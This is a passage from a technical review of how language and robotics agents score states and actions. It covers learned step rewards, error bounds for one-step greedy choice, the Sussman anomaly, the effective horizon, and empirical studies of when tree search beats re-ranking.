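β log[π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = Q(s,a) − β log Z(s).

The last term, β log Z(s), equals V(s), so the right-hand side is the advantage. Both Q and V include the penalties for later actions. The result also holds when users and tools respond unpredictably, because Q averages over their responses.

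For example, suppose the reference model gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each, their Q-values are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The best policy then chooses them 73% and 27% of the time. The logarithms of the ratios between these probabilities and the reference model's are +0.38 and −0.62, which differ by 1, just as the Q-values do. Scoring a recorded episode only requires running both models over the text once, without repeating any actions.

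The proof assumes that training has found the best policy for its objective and that the reference model is the correct one. Oh et al. acknowledge that outsiders can rarely check the first assumption, and that developers seldom release the intermediate models needed for the second. The recovered advantage also depends on the reward the developers used, which may have little to do with booking flights or buying shoes.

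In a controlled experiment on how much the reference matters, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and used the progress advantage to choose among 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. With the true reference, they got a successful attempt every time. With an earlier base model as a substitute, they did only 4.1 percentage points better than random choice. In FrozenLake, a game in which moves sometimes go in an unintended direction, every reference they tried helped by a similar amount, but all fell far short of a perfect choice.

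The main experiments used publicly available pairs of models, so they mostly relied on substitutes. The table gives the average success rate on four benchmarks of tool use, shopping and customer service when each scorer chooses among eight attempts. ThinkPRM-14B is a process reward model trained on mathematics.

| Method | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempt | 33.1% | 54.7% |
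| Single attempt without random sampling | 33.4% | 54.6% |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| Progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| Perfect choice | 45.4% | 67.5% |

The gains over a single attempt came entirely from shopping and airline customer service. On the other two benchmarks, the progress advantage did no better than a single attempt without random sampling. The results are also optimistic because Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways to combine token scores into one score for an episode and reported the best for each setting. With one combination for all settings, the progress advantage still had the best average rank of the eight methods, but they had picked that combination using the same results.

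The scores can also help predict whether an episode will succeed. The measure is the probability that a successful episode scores higher than a failed one, with 0.5 being chance. Averaged over four models, the progress advantage reached 0.78 on airline tasks and 0.69 on retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted as a judge, reached 0.64 on airline tasks and 0.82 on retail tasks. There were only 50 airline tasks, and the researchers do not claim that the difference is statistically significant.

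A score from one model can help rank another model's finished episodes. When Gemma4-4B and its reference scored airline episodes by two Qwen models, they reached 0.75 and 0.73, about the same as the 0.72 and 0.74 the Qwen models reached on their own episodes. This doesn't show that one model's score can be used to choose another model's next action.

### Credit for facts

When an agent answers questions by searching, the useful product of a step is often a fact. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) uses these facts to turn final results into step rewards. Its system, FactAgent, can search, record facts from what it has read, or answer. It attempts each question several times, and software groups facts that mean the same thing, such as "A was born in B" and "A originates from B".

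If a group of facts appears in N attempts, of which S succeed, its estimated success rate is (S + 0.5)/(N + 1). The added constants prevent an estimate of 100% from a single lucky attempt. The utility of the group is this rate minus the average success rate of all attempts at the question.

Suppose the question is where the director of a certain film was born, and four of eight attempts succeed.

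| Fact | Attempts that record it | Successes | Estimated rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The director's birthplace | 3 | 3 | 0.875 | +0.375 |
| The film's budget | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| The birthplace of someone with the same name | 4 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| The director's name | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0 |

The budget gets credit by coincidence. The director's name gets none because every attempt found it, even though the agent can't answer without it. This does little harm in training, since the name can't explain why some attempts succeeded and others failed. But it shows that utility measures how strongly a fact is associated with success in these attempts, not whether the answer depends on it.

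FactAgent adds up the utilities of all recorded facts and applies tanh to keep the total between −1 and 1. The step reward is the change in this number. Recording the director's birthplace after the name earns tanh(0.375) = 0.36, of which 80% goes to the recording step and 20% to the search that found the fact. Training adds half of this reward to the signal from the final answer. The paper justifies this with the shaping theorem, but FactAgent doesn't reset the final total to zero, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

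On seven question-answering benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter FactAgent gave the exact answer to 51.2% of questions, compared with 48.0% for the best competing system. Without the step rewards, its score fell to 40.5%. The drop was larger for questions that require several facts (45.8% to 31.4%) than for those that require one (55.5% to 47.5%).

That comparison probably overstates the general benefit of step rewards. Search-R1, an earlier agent that also learns only from final answers and searches the same copy of Wikipedia, scored 43.2%. FactAgent receives only its recorded facts and the latest search result, so it depends more than Search-R1 on learning what to record. The best competing system, ReSearch, also learns only from final answers, though it had the advantage of Google Search.

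### Success alone against a hand-made reward

*World-Value-Action Model* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two sources of scores more directly in a robotics experiment. Its system controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. It generates possible futures as video, scores them with a value module, and repeatedly shifts its search toward the high-scoring ones before choosing its actions.

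The value module originally learned from a hand-designed dense reward. Most of this reward measured how closely the camera images and the robot's joint positions matched those at the end of a demonstration, and the rest penalized abrupt movements. Li and colleagues then retrained only the value module, using a reward for success alone. The table gives success rates (in percent) on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark whose four parts vary the layout, the objects, the goal and the length of the task.

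| Reward used to train the value module | Layout | Objects | Goal | Long tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made dense reward | 99.6 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 94.4 | 98.1 |
| Success only | 98.8 | 99.4 | 98.0 | 97.4 | 98.4 |
| No planning | 99.0 | 99.6 | 95.0 | 91.8 | 96.4 |

The planner needs a score for every future it considers, and the value module provided one although its training reward came only at the end. A dense score can therefore be learned from a sparse reward, in this case without a hand-designed measure of similarity to the goal. The 0.3-point difference in the average is too small to show that either reward is better. Most of these tasks are also so easy for the system that the value module can add little, since the same repeated search without value guidance still averaged 97.1%. The long tasks leave more room for improvement, and there the value learned from success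 did 3 points better than the one learned from the dense reward.

The result may be partly due to the training data, which consisted of expert demonstrations. If every recorded episode succeeds, the episodes differ only in how soon they succeed, and with a discount the learned value reflects only how many steps remain. That can be enough to guide a robot through familiar tasks. It would not help with the broken cabinet, because a value function can't learn to recognize a dead end from episodes that never reach one.

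## When scoring one step ahead is enough

The optimal value of a state accounts for everything that can follow from it, including a cabinet that no longer opens. An agent with a perfect value function therefore never needs to simulate more than one step ahead. Real scores contain errors, so whether one step is enough depends on how large the errors are and how much the options differ in value.

### Order and gaps

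Suppose that every action has a predictable result, the only reward comes at the end, and a discount makes delay costly. One-step scoring is then optimal if the score ranks the possible next states in the same order as the optimal value function, V\*, with a successfully finished task counted as the best state. Only the order matters, so a score that is 0.3 too high everywhere leads to the same choices as V\*, and so does one that squares every value.

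Ranking states in the right order is no longer enough when results are uncertain, because the agent then has to average the scores of several states. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 0.6, while another leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. The first action is better, since the second is worth 0.5 on average. Squaring the values keeps the states in the same order, but the first action now scores 0.36 and the second still scores 0.5, so the agent takes the gamble. Rewards along the way cause a similar problem, since the agent adds them to the score and both have to be on the same scale.

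Scores with small errors can still rank the next states correctly. Let ε be the largest error in the score of any next state. In the worst case, the score is ε too low for the best next state and ε too high for the second-best, which narrows the gap between them by 2ε. One-step scoring will therefore choose correctly whenever the true gap is larger than 2ε. This also holds when an action's result is uncertain and its score is an average over the possible next states, because the average error can't exceed the largest one.

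Suppose the agent is at the microwave with a cold mug and makes no mistakes after its next action. With a discount of 0.95, heating the mug leads to a state worth 0.950. The table compares this action with three alternatives.

| Alternative to heating the mug | V\* of the next state | Gap | Error must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the inventory | 0.903 | 0.048 | 0.024 |
| Take the cold mug to the cabinet | 0.857 | 0.093 | 0.046 |
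| Break the mug | 0 | 0.950 | 0.475 |

A rough score is enough to avoid the disaster, but telling a useful step from an idle one takes much more precision. This also gets harder far from the goal, because discounting shrinks all the values. With 100 steps left, the two differ by only 0.0003. Scoring states by the number of steps remaining gives the same order and keeps the difference at one step, but estimating that number to within half a step is also hard at such a distance.

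The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because errors that all the next states share cancel out when the agent compares those states. The next states also often resemble each other closely. This may help explain why Shen and colleagues' agent did better when it ranked actions one step ahead with StateFactory, even though StateFactory's scores are far from true values.

### What a wrong choice can cost

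If the gap is small, choosing the wrong action costs little at that step. The danger is that the losses add up.

Suppose the score V̂ is within ε of V\* in every state. The agent takes action a, which leads to state s′, although the best action is b, which leads to s″. Since the agent preferred a,

r(s,a) + γV̂(s′) ≥ r(s,b) + γV̂(s″).

Replacing V̂ with V\* changes each side by at most γε. The true values therefore satisfy

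Q\*(s,a) ≥ Q\*(s,b) − 2γε.

One choice costs at most 2γε if the agent acts optimally afterward. But the agent may make another such mistake at the next step, where the loss counts γ times as much, and again at every step after that. The total is at most

2γε + γ·2γε + γ²·2γε + … = 2γε / (1 − γ).

The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* state the bound in this form. In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee (1994) concluded from a bound of this kind that small errors in a value function can't make a greedy agent arbitrarily bad.

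If the episode has H decisions, the sum has H terms and equals 2γε(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ). Without a discount, it is 2εH, so the possible loss grows in proportion to the length of the task.

For a discount of 0.95 and an error of 0.05, the bound is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05 = 1.9. When returns lie between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than 1, so this bound is uninformative. The finite version is more useful for short tasks, limiting the loss to 0.50 over six decisions, but it exceeds 1 at fifteen decisions or more. Without a discount, it reaches 1 at ten decisions.

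The lecture notes suggest that the bound is probably loose, but some tasks reach it exactly. Suppose an agent can wait in a room with a penalty of 0.095 per step or leave with no penalty, and there are no other rewards. Leaving is best, and V\* is zero both inside and outside. If the score is 0.05 inside and −0.05 outside, the two actions tie at −0.0475. An agent that breaks the tie by waiting receives the penalty at every step, for a total discounted loss of 1.9.

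Small errors can also make the agent fail the mug task. At the microwave, suppose the score is 0.93 for the unchanged kitchen (true value 0.903) and 0.92 for the kitchen with a hot mug (true value 0.950). Neither error exceeds 0.03, yet the agent keeps checking its inventory, which leaves the kitchen unchanged, and never earns a reward. If the only alternative to heating the mug were breaking it, errors more than ten times as large would do no harm. A scorer's average error is therefore little help in predicting whether one-step scoring will work, unless one also knows the gaps between the true values of the states the agent must choose between.

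### The Sussman anomaly

A puzzle with three blocks illustrates the role of the score. Block C is on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is to stack A on B and B on C. Each move takes a block with nothing on top of it and puts it on the table or on another free block.

AI researchers call this puzzle the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who first described it. It exposed a weakness in planning programs of the early 1970s, which tried to complete one subgoal before starting the next. One-step scoring also fails on this puzzle if the score is the number of subgoals met. The agent has three possible first moves.

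| First move | Subgoals met afterward | Moves still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Put C on the table | 0 | 2 |
| Put C on B | 0 | 3 |
| Put B on C | 1 | 4 |

An agent that counts subgoals puts B on C, which is the worst of the three moves. The blocks now form a single tower with A at the bottom, although A has to end up on top. Only B can move, and it can only go back on the table. This restores the original puzzle, so the agent puts B on C again and keeps repeating these two moves.

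The count would be unreliable even if C were already on the table, because it would give one point both for putting B on C, which is correct, and for putting A on B, which traps B under A.

Now suppose the score is the number of moves still needed, and the agent chooses the move that leads to the lowest score. It puts C on the table (2 left), B on C (1 left) and A on B (0 left). This solves the puzzle without simulating anything beyond the next state. If the only reward is 1 for finishing, a state that needs n more moves has a value of γⁿ⁻¹, so this score ranks the states exactly as V\* does.

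An agent using the subgoal count would also solve the puzzle if it looked two moves ahead, because putting C on the table is the only first move that lets it have a subgoal in place after the second. Searching deeper can therefore compensate for a bad score. But the problem is the score rather than the depth, since one step is enough when the score is right.

The correct score is easy to compute here because three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, so a program can work backward from the goal and label each one with the number of steps remaining. In a real kitchen, calculating that number would mean solving the task first, so designers have to rely on estimates. An estimate that counts visible achievements can be wrong in the same way as the subgoal count.

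### A case against step-by-step scoring

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that this kind of failure is built into the way language agents work. In their view, an agent that reasons step by step follows a greedy policy. At each step it picks the action with the best local score, such as how plausible the action seems, and it can't revise that choice in light of what happens later. They support this with three propositions.

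Wang and colleagues first consider a greedy agent, which always takes the highest-scoring action. Suppose it scores a left door higher than a right one. There is nothing behind the left door, but if the agent went through the right door, its next action would collect a reward of M. The agent goes left and gets 0. Since M can be any number, there is no limit to how much reward the agent can lose.

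The second proposition extends this to beam search. If the beam keeps B partial plans, the environment has B + 1 worthless doors with a score of 1 and one good door with a score of 0. The worthless doors fill the beam, and the search drops the good door before finding the reward. A wider beam doesn't solve the problem, because the environment can always have more worthless doors.

The third proposition tests a planner with one step of lookahead in the first environment. The planner simulates going through each door and taking the next action, finds the reward on the right, and chooses correctly. This lookahead is longer than one step as the paper's appendix defines it, because the planner adds up the rewards for two actions. Under that definition, a one-step planner counts only the immediate reward, which is zero for both doors, so it would fall back on the score and fail as well. The appendix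 also proves that any fixed depth can fail if the reward lies just beyond it.

The proofs are correct for the scores they describe, but they don't apply to an accurate value function. Wang and colleagues fix the score first and then build an environment in which it is wrong. They state that they don't assume any relation between the score and future rewards. In the two-door environment, using V\* as the score would give the right door M and the left door 0, so the greedy agent would go right. With the same change, beam search would rank the good door first.

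Another weakness of the beam in the second proposition is that it ranks plans by the sum of their step scores. This would be a mistake even with perfect values, for the same reason that adding up Q-values misled the agent in Jia and colleagues' two-room task. A beam search that uses a value function should rank each partial plan by the rewards collected so far plus the value of its latest state.

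The propositions, then, rule out choosing actions by how good they look without estimating where they lead. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model's judgments have this defect.

### What the experiments measure

Wang and colleagues' main experiments use knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things such as people, places and films. To answer a question, the agent starts at something the question mentions and follows links until it reaches the answer. Many questions need only one or two links, and harder ones typically need up to four. The researchers gave the agent a part of the graph that always contained a route to the answer, so missing information could not cause a failure.

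The researchers compared four ways of choosing the next link. The single-step agent takes the link with the highest score, and the beam search keeps eight partial routes. The lookahead agent simulates two steps and adds up their scores. The fourth, their own planner FLARE, uses Monte Carlo tree search. For each choice, it runs 16 simulations of up to three steps, has a language model rate the simulated routes against each other, and uses the average ratings to choose a link.

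The researchers studied early mistakes by identifying traps at the first step. A trap is an action that the step score ranks near the top but that leaves the answer unreachable or much farther away than another available action would. A recovery means the agent left the best route but still found the answer. The table gives averages over three sets of questions.

| Planner | Chose a trap first | Recovered after first error | Average step of first error |
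|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 5.4% | 1.6 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 2.0 |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 2.8 |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 3.2 |

Beam search fell into more traps than the single-step agent, so comparing more options with the same faulty score made the first choice worse. The first choice also accounted for most of the difference between planners. They performed about equally well when forced to start with a correct action, and all of them failed when forced to start with a trap.

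These rates show how each planner behaves when the score is wrong, but not how often that happens. The researchers selected the traps because the score ranked them highly, so an accurate score would have produced few or no traps. The overall results are a better guide to the practical benefit. On CWQ, the set with the hardest questions, average accuracy across four language models and two agent designs was 59.8% for the single step, 63.3% for beam search, 66.5% for lookahead and 71.8% for FLARE.

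Planning sometimes let a smaller model match or beat a larger one. With one agent design, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using FLARE answered 73.9% of the CWQ questions, while GPT-4o choosing one step at a time answered 68.6%. With the other design, both answered about 58%. All the models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may evaluate single steps better.

FLARE and the single-step agent differ in scorer as well as depth, so depth alone doesn't explain FLARE's advantage. FLARE's language model compares whole simulated routes, while the single-step agent scores each link separately. Isolating the effect of depth would require having the same language model compare single-step routes. The simple lookahead agent provides cleaner evidence because it uses the ordinary step score and changes only the number of steps. Its gain of 6.7 points on CWQ suggests that more depth helps when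 the score is poor.

The researchers also tested 200 household tasks in ALFWorld with GPT-4o-mini. ReAct, which chooses one action at a time, succeeded on 61.3%. Adding beam search raised this to 66.7%, a tree search that commits to a whole plan reached 73.5%, and FLARE reached 77.8%. With 200 tasks, each figure has a sampling error of about 3 points, so FLARE's gain over ReAct is clear, but its gain over the other tree search could be due to chance.

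Another result fits the argument less well. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, which reasons before it acts but builds no search tree, succeeded on 77.4% of the tasks, a difference of less than half a percentage point from FLARE. Wang and colleagues classify such reasoning as partial lookahead and describe reinforcement learning as planning done in advance and stored in the model's parameters. That description is reasonable, but it also means that an agent can learn to account for distant consequences without simulating them at every decision.

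### Rewards that need no lookahead

One-step scoring relies on a value function to represent the future. An agent that considers only its next reward has no value function, so it depends much more on the reward itself. Malegaonkar and colleagues prove that such an agent is optimal, even compared with agents that plan ahead and remember everything, if the reward is both structurally dense (no reward machine can reproduce the expected return without storing the history the task requires) and potentially dense (no potential-based term would help the agent).

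By the first condition, the current observation and the machine's internal state together fully describe the situation, so an optimal value function V\* exists for these descriptions. Adding V\* as a potential turns each reward into an advantage, so an agent that maximizes its next reward then acts optimally. If the agent were worse than optimal without V\*, adding it would increase the agent's return. By the second condition, no potential can do this, so the agent must already have been optimal.

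The theorem's second condition nearly assumes the conclusion, so the theorem is close to a definition. To check that condition directly, a designer would have to know whether the agent already acts optimally. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a reward can arrive at every step without meeting the theorem's conditions.

In a simplified version of Malegaonkar and colleagues' corridor task, for example, the agent has to choose one of two objects at a junction, and a nearby room shows which one is correct. At the start, one of its four actions leads to the room and the other three lead straight to the junction. None of the four earns anything, so an agent that considers only its next reward picks one at random. It visits the room a quarter of the time and then always chooses correctly. Otherwise it guesses, so it succeeds 62.5% of the time (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5). With V\* as a potential,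 going straight to the junction earns a negative reward, so the agent always visits the room first. Language agents face the same choice when they decide whether to gather information before acting, such as by opening a drawer or reading a file.

The second condition is meaningful only if the first one holds. In a small version of the hidden-path task, the agent chooses left or right, one of which is a trap. A machine with a single state treats "went left and fell" and "went right and fell" as the same situation, although they require opposite actions. Any potential based on this machine leaves the two actions tied, so no potential can help. The reward therefore appears to be potentially dense even though the agent is far from optimal. A text description that leaves out an important detail can hide a scorer's mistakes in the same way.

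### When even a random agent's values work

A score can be far from V\* and still lead to the right choices. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) provide evidence for this in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They listed every state in 155 environments from common benchmarks, including shortened Atari games and small grid worlds, so they could calculate exact values instead of estimating them.

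They then calculated the Q-values of an agent that picks every action at random. In 104 of the 155 environments, always taking the action with the highest Q-value was optimal. This was true in 80 of the 95 environments that PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, could solve within five million steps, compared with 24 of the 60 it couldn't.

The mug task shows how this is possible. Suppose each of the six steps offers five actions, one right and four that ruin the task. After the right first action, a random agent finishes the task with probability (1/5)⁵, or 0.00032. A perfect agent would finish with probability 1, so the random agent's value is too low by almost 1. But the other four actions have a value of 0, so the right one still ranks highest.

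But the gap is also only 0.00032, which makes it hard to detect. An agent that doesn't know the exact values has to estimate them from experience, and 100 random attempts after the right action have a 97% chance of producing no success, in which case all five actions would look equally bad.

Laidlaw and colleagues combine the two difficulties, depth and precision, in a measure called the effective horizon. It describes a simple planner that tries every sequence of k actions, continues each one at random m times, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average result. If A is the number of actions available at each step, the effective horizon is the smallest possible value of

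H = k + log_A(m),

where m is large enough for the planner to find the best policy at least half the time. For an episode of T steps, the planner needs T²Aᴴ steps of experience. In the example above, k can be 1, but m has to be around 3,125, or 5⁵. The effective horizon is therefore about 6, which is the full length of the task.

Now suppose each correct action earns 1 until the first mistake. The random agent's value for the right first action is about 1.25, and for a wrong one it is still 0. A few attempts are enough to tell them apart, so the effective horizon is much shorter. The horizon stays the same if the agent receives the total at the end, because the random continuations also run to the end. In this comparison, the final reward is hard to learn from because it gives no credit for partial success, not because it arrives late.

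The measure predicts the behaviour of real algorithms fairly well. Its estimate of how much experience a task requires had a rank correlation of 0.81 with how much PPO needed, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier measure. It was worse at predicting how much reward shaping would help in grid worlds, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, another common algorithm. An earlier measure reached 0.70 for DQN.

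All of these environments are deterministic. In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added a 25% chance at each step that the environment would repeat the previous action. In more than half of the modified environments, acting greedily on the random agent's values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. Many of the others needed only two to five steps of lookahead. The follow-up's bound on the experience required grows with 1/gap², so halving the gap quadruples the bound.

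The approach fails when the best option leads to a reward that a random agent would usually miss. Suppose one room has five buttons, one worth 1 and the others worth nothing, while every button in another room is worth 0.5. A random agent earns an average of 0.2 in the first room and 0.5 in the second, so its values are higher for the second room even though a competent agent could earn twice as much in the first. Looking one action further solves this because the planner then compares the best button in each room. In 51 of the original 155 environments, acting greedily on the random agent's values was not reliably optimal.

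These were games and grid worlds with at most 18 actions per step. A language agent that typed random commands would almost never finish a task, so its values would be nearly impossible to estimate. But the planner can use any policy for its continuations, and a language model is a much better starting point. Taking the action with the highest exact Q-value under some policy never does worse than following that policy, and AgentPRM relies on estimates of such values for the agent it guides. One-step scoring with a model's own values still has the weakness shown in the two rooms, as when the weak agent's values were higher for renaming files by hand than for writing a script.

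## What deeper lookahead adds and what it costs

When a score ranks the next states wrongly, simulating further ahead can reveal the mistake. But each additional step takes more computation and relies on another prediction from the world model. Whether the extra steps are worthwhile depends on how the search uses its scores.

### What a score does inside a search

Suppose the agent in the mug task is holding a cold mug, and the planner compares going to the microwave with going to the cabinet. It simulates two possible follow-up actions for each.

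| First action | Score after one step | Second action | Reward | Score after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the microwave | 0.60 | Heat the mug | 0 | 0.90 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.60 | Put the mug down | 0 | 0.30 |
| Go to the cabinet | 0.70 | Put the cold mug in | 0 | 0.65 |
| Go to the cabinet | 0.70 | Go to the microwave | 0 | 0.60 |

With terminal rewards only, all four branches of this tree have a reward of 0, so the planner has to pick one arbitrarily. To find a reward, it would have to simulate all four remaining steps of the task.

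Scores let the planner compare the four leaves, the states where the simulation stops. If it then gives each first action the score of the best leaf that action leads to, the microwave gets 0.90 and the cabinet gets 0.65, so the agent goes to the microwave instead of the cabinet, which one-step scoring would have chosen.

The rule for passing scores back also matters. If each first action receives the average of its leaves, the cabinet scores higher than the microwave, 0.625 to 0.60, because the low score for putting the mug down lowers the microwave's average. Monte Carlo tree search also averages, but it visits promising branches more often. If four of its five visits after the microwave go to heating the mug, the microwave's average is 0.78. Wei and colleagues recommend the maximum for tasks with a reliable pass-or-fail check, such as code with tests, and the average for tasks with noisy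 scores, such as mathematics.

Scores also determine which branches the planner explores first and which it drops. Here the score after one step favours the cabinet. A planner that merely starts there loses some time, but a beam search that keeps only one state drops the microwave and never reaches the 0.90 score. Deeper lookahead can't correct a mistake on a branch that the planner has dropped.

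### How depth reduces the scorer's error

A planner with lookahead depth h chooses the first action of the sequence that maximizes

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ + γʰV̂(sₕ),

where V̂ is the score and sₕ is the state after h steps. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that this is the same as one-step scoring with an improved score.

The improvement comes from repeated backups. A backup replaces a state's score with the best available sum of the next reward and the discounted score of the state after it. If V̂ is within ε of the optimal value everywhere and the world model is exact, only the discounted part can be wrong, so the new score is within γε. A search of depth h performs h − 1 backups before it compares the first actions, which reduces the error to γʰ⁻¹ε. Substituting this into the one-step bound from the previous section gives a maximum loss of

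2γʰε / (1 − γ).

The table uses the same numbers as before, a discount of 0.95 and an error of 0.05, with five actions per step.

| Depth | Maximum loss | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 9.8 million |
| 30 | 0.43 | 9.3 × 10²⁰ |

When returns lie between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative until depth 14, where it first falls below 1. Each extra step shrinks the loss by only 5% but multiplies the number of sequences by five. No planner can try them all, so practical searches sample a few and risk missing the best one. A search that reaches the end of the task does better than the bound suggests, because it uses the real outcome instead of the score.

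### Errors in the world model

The bound assumes that every simulated state is correct. Even a perfect scorer doesn't help if the agent won't reach the state being scored. If a world model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets three steps in a row right 86% of the time, ten steps 60% and thirty steps 21%.

A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of error trade off. Let p be the accuracy per simulated step, and suppose one wrong prediction can make a plan's estimated value wrong by as much as 1, the full range. If all h predictions are correct, the error is at most γʰε. The expected error is therefore at most

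pʰγʰε + (1 − pʰ).

The table uses a rough scorer, with ε = 0.3 and a discount of 0.95.

| Depth | Exact world model | 99% accurate per step | 95% accurate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

The best of these depths is 30 with an exact model, 10 with a 99% accurate one and 1 with a 95% accurate one. A more accurate scorer would reduce the best depth, because deeper search would have less scoring error to remove. The calculation overstates the harm from model errors, since many wrong predictions concern details that don't affect the plan.

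*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a formal bound with the same two parts, a scorer error that shrinks with depth and a model error that accumulates. The bound divides by 1 − γʰ instead of 1 − γ, which fits an agent that carries out all h actions before it plans again. With an exact model and the numbers from the first table, this lowers the maximum loss at depth 10 from 1.20 to 0.15, because the agent relies on the scorer less often. But when the model is inexact, replanning after every action lets the agent correct for wrong predictions as soon as it sees the real state.

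Liu and colleagues observed this trade-off in ALFWorld. They broke predicted and real states down into simple facts and measured how well the facts matched. The match got worse as their planner, Imagine-then-Plan, looked further ahead. The agent's success rate rose up to three steps of lookahead and then fell.

### How accurate the scorer has to be

The scorer's accuracy also determines whether tree search beats simpler ways to use the same model. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) studied this with database queries and short Python programs that solve grade-school math problems. One language model wrote the programs, and a second, the discriminator, estimated the probability that each was correct.

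The study compared three planning methods. Re-ranking generates five complete programs and picks the one with the highest score. Iterative correction revises a program for up to ten rounds. Tree search builds a program one piece at a time. To score each piece, the first model completes the program and the discriminator judges the result.

To control the discriminator's accuracy, the researchers first simulated one that returned the correct score s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. When τ was 0.8 or lower, tree search did worse than both other methods. At 0.9, its results rose sharply and it began to overtake them. With a perfect discriminator, it solved 76.2% of the problems in Spider, a set of database questions, compared with 71.0% for re-ranking. Its gains on the other two test sets were not statistically significant.

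With real discriminators, tree search never did significantly better than re-ranking. The discriminator that gave the best results on Spider had extra training, and its input included what each query returned when run. Given one correct and one incorrect query, it scored the correct one higher 88.5% of the time. With this discriminator, re-ranking solved 70.3% of the problems and tree search solved 67.5%. On Bird, a harder database set, re-ranking took 16 seconds per question and tree search took 266. Across all the discriminators they timed, tree search took 15 to 23 times as long.

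The researchers also examined 28 Spider questions that re-ranking answered correctly and tree search did not. In 17, the discriminator scored a wrong query above a correct one, and in the other 11, the search stopped before it found a correct query. Even a perfect discriminator sometimes failed to guide the early search on Bird, because every partial query scored 0 until the search found a correct query. This left the branches tied, as in the mug example.

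As a discriminator, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 90.0% accuracy on Spider when it could see the query results, but tree search still solved slightly fewer problems with it (66.0%) than re-ranking did (67.0%). GPT-4-Turbo reached 93.8% on the mathematics problems, but it was too expensive to include in the planning tests. No real discriminator in those tests was more accurate than 90%, so the evidence that a better one would make tree search worthwhile comes only from the simulation.

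### What newer scorers have changed

Anjum (2025), in *When Reasoning Beats Scale*, tested whether reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, make better discriminators. Re-ranking with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 56.0% of the same 400 Spider questions. Re-ranking with a conventional model almost nine times as large solved 54.0%, only eight fewer questions.

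In direct comparisons, however, the small reasoning model preferred the correct query 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Discarding queries that didn't run raised this to 78%. Letting the model reason for more than about 1,000 tokens added almost nothing. Anjum used only re-ranking, so the study shows that small discriminators have improved, but not that they are good enough for tree search.

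*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested tree search with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and a process reward model of the same size. The table gives average accuracy over 23 sets of problems.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of eight complete solutions | 72.7% |
| Beam search | 71.9% |
| Greedy search, six candidates per step | 71.6% |
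| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of eight solutions correct | 79.8% |

No tree search beat choosing among complete solutions, although the searches generated much more text. Giving the greedy search 20 candidates per step instead of six did not help either. The last row shows that the mathematics model often produced a correct solution that the scorer did not pick.

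The scores were also less reliable early in a solution, with a correlation to final-answer correctness of about 0.5 near the end but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. A tree search must use these weaker early scores as well, while choosing among finished solutions relies on the scores at the end, where they are most accurate. The Monte Carlo search avoided this problem by completing each solution before scoring it, which may explain why it ranked best among the tree searches. Both of these 2025 studies used small models, and Cinquin and colleagues tested only one pair, so neither study shows how well the strongest models of 2026 would guide a search.

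*Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) found that search wastes some effort exploring the same idea repeatedly, because trees often contain several states that differ only in wording. It also found that scorers gave unstable results, and that it helped to train them with a form of temporal-difference learning and to average several scorers.

### Where search pays

Wei and colleagues conclude in their August 2026 survey that tree search works best when a reliable check can identify a correct final answer. The main examples are mathematics problems with numerical answers and programs with tests. Studies of such tasks routinely report gains of 10–40% over greedy decoding, in which a model writes one answer by always choosing the most likely next token. Greedy decoding is a weak baseline, because making several attempts and applying a reliable check would also improve on a single answer. The range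 therefore overstates what the tree itself contributes.

The survey identifies three situations in which search is a poor choice. If the scorer is only weakly related to success, a larger search finds more states whose scores are too high, and results can get worse. If the task is short or easy, search has little room to improve results. If checking takes a lot of resources, the planner can't explore far. In these cases, Wei and colleagues recommend re-ranking a few answers or taking a vote among them.

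They also propose that researchers report computing costs in a standard form. The approximate cost of one task is

2 × P₁ × T₁ + 2 × P₂ × T₂ + the cost of final checks,

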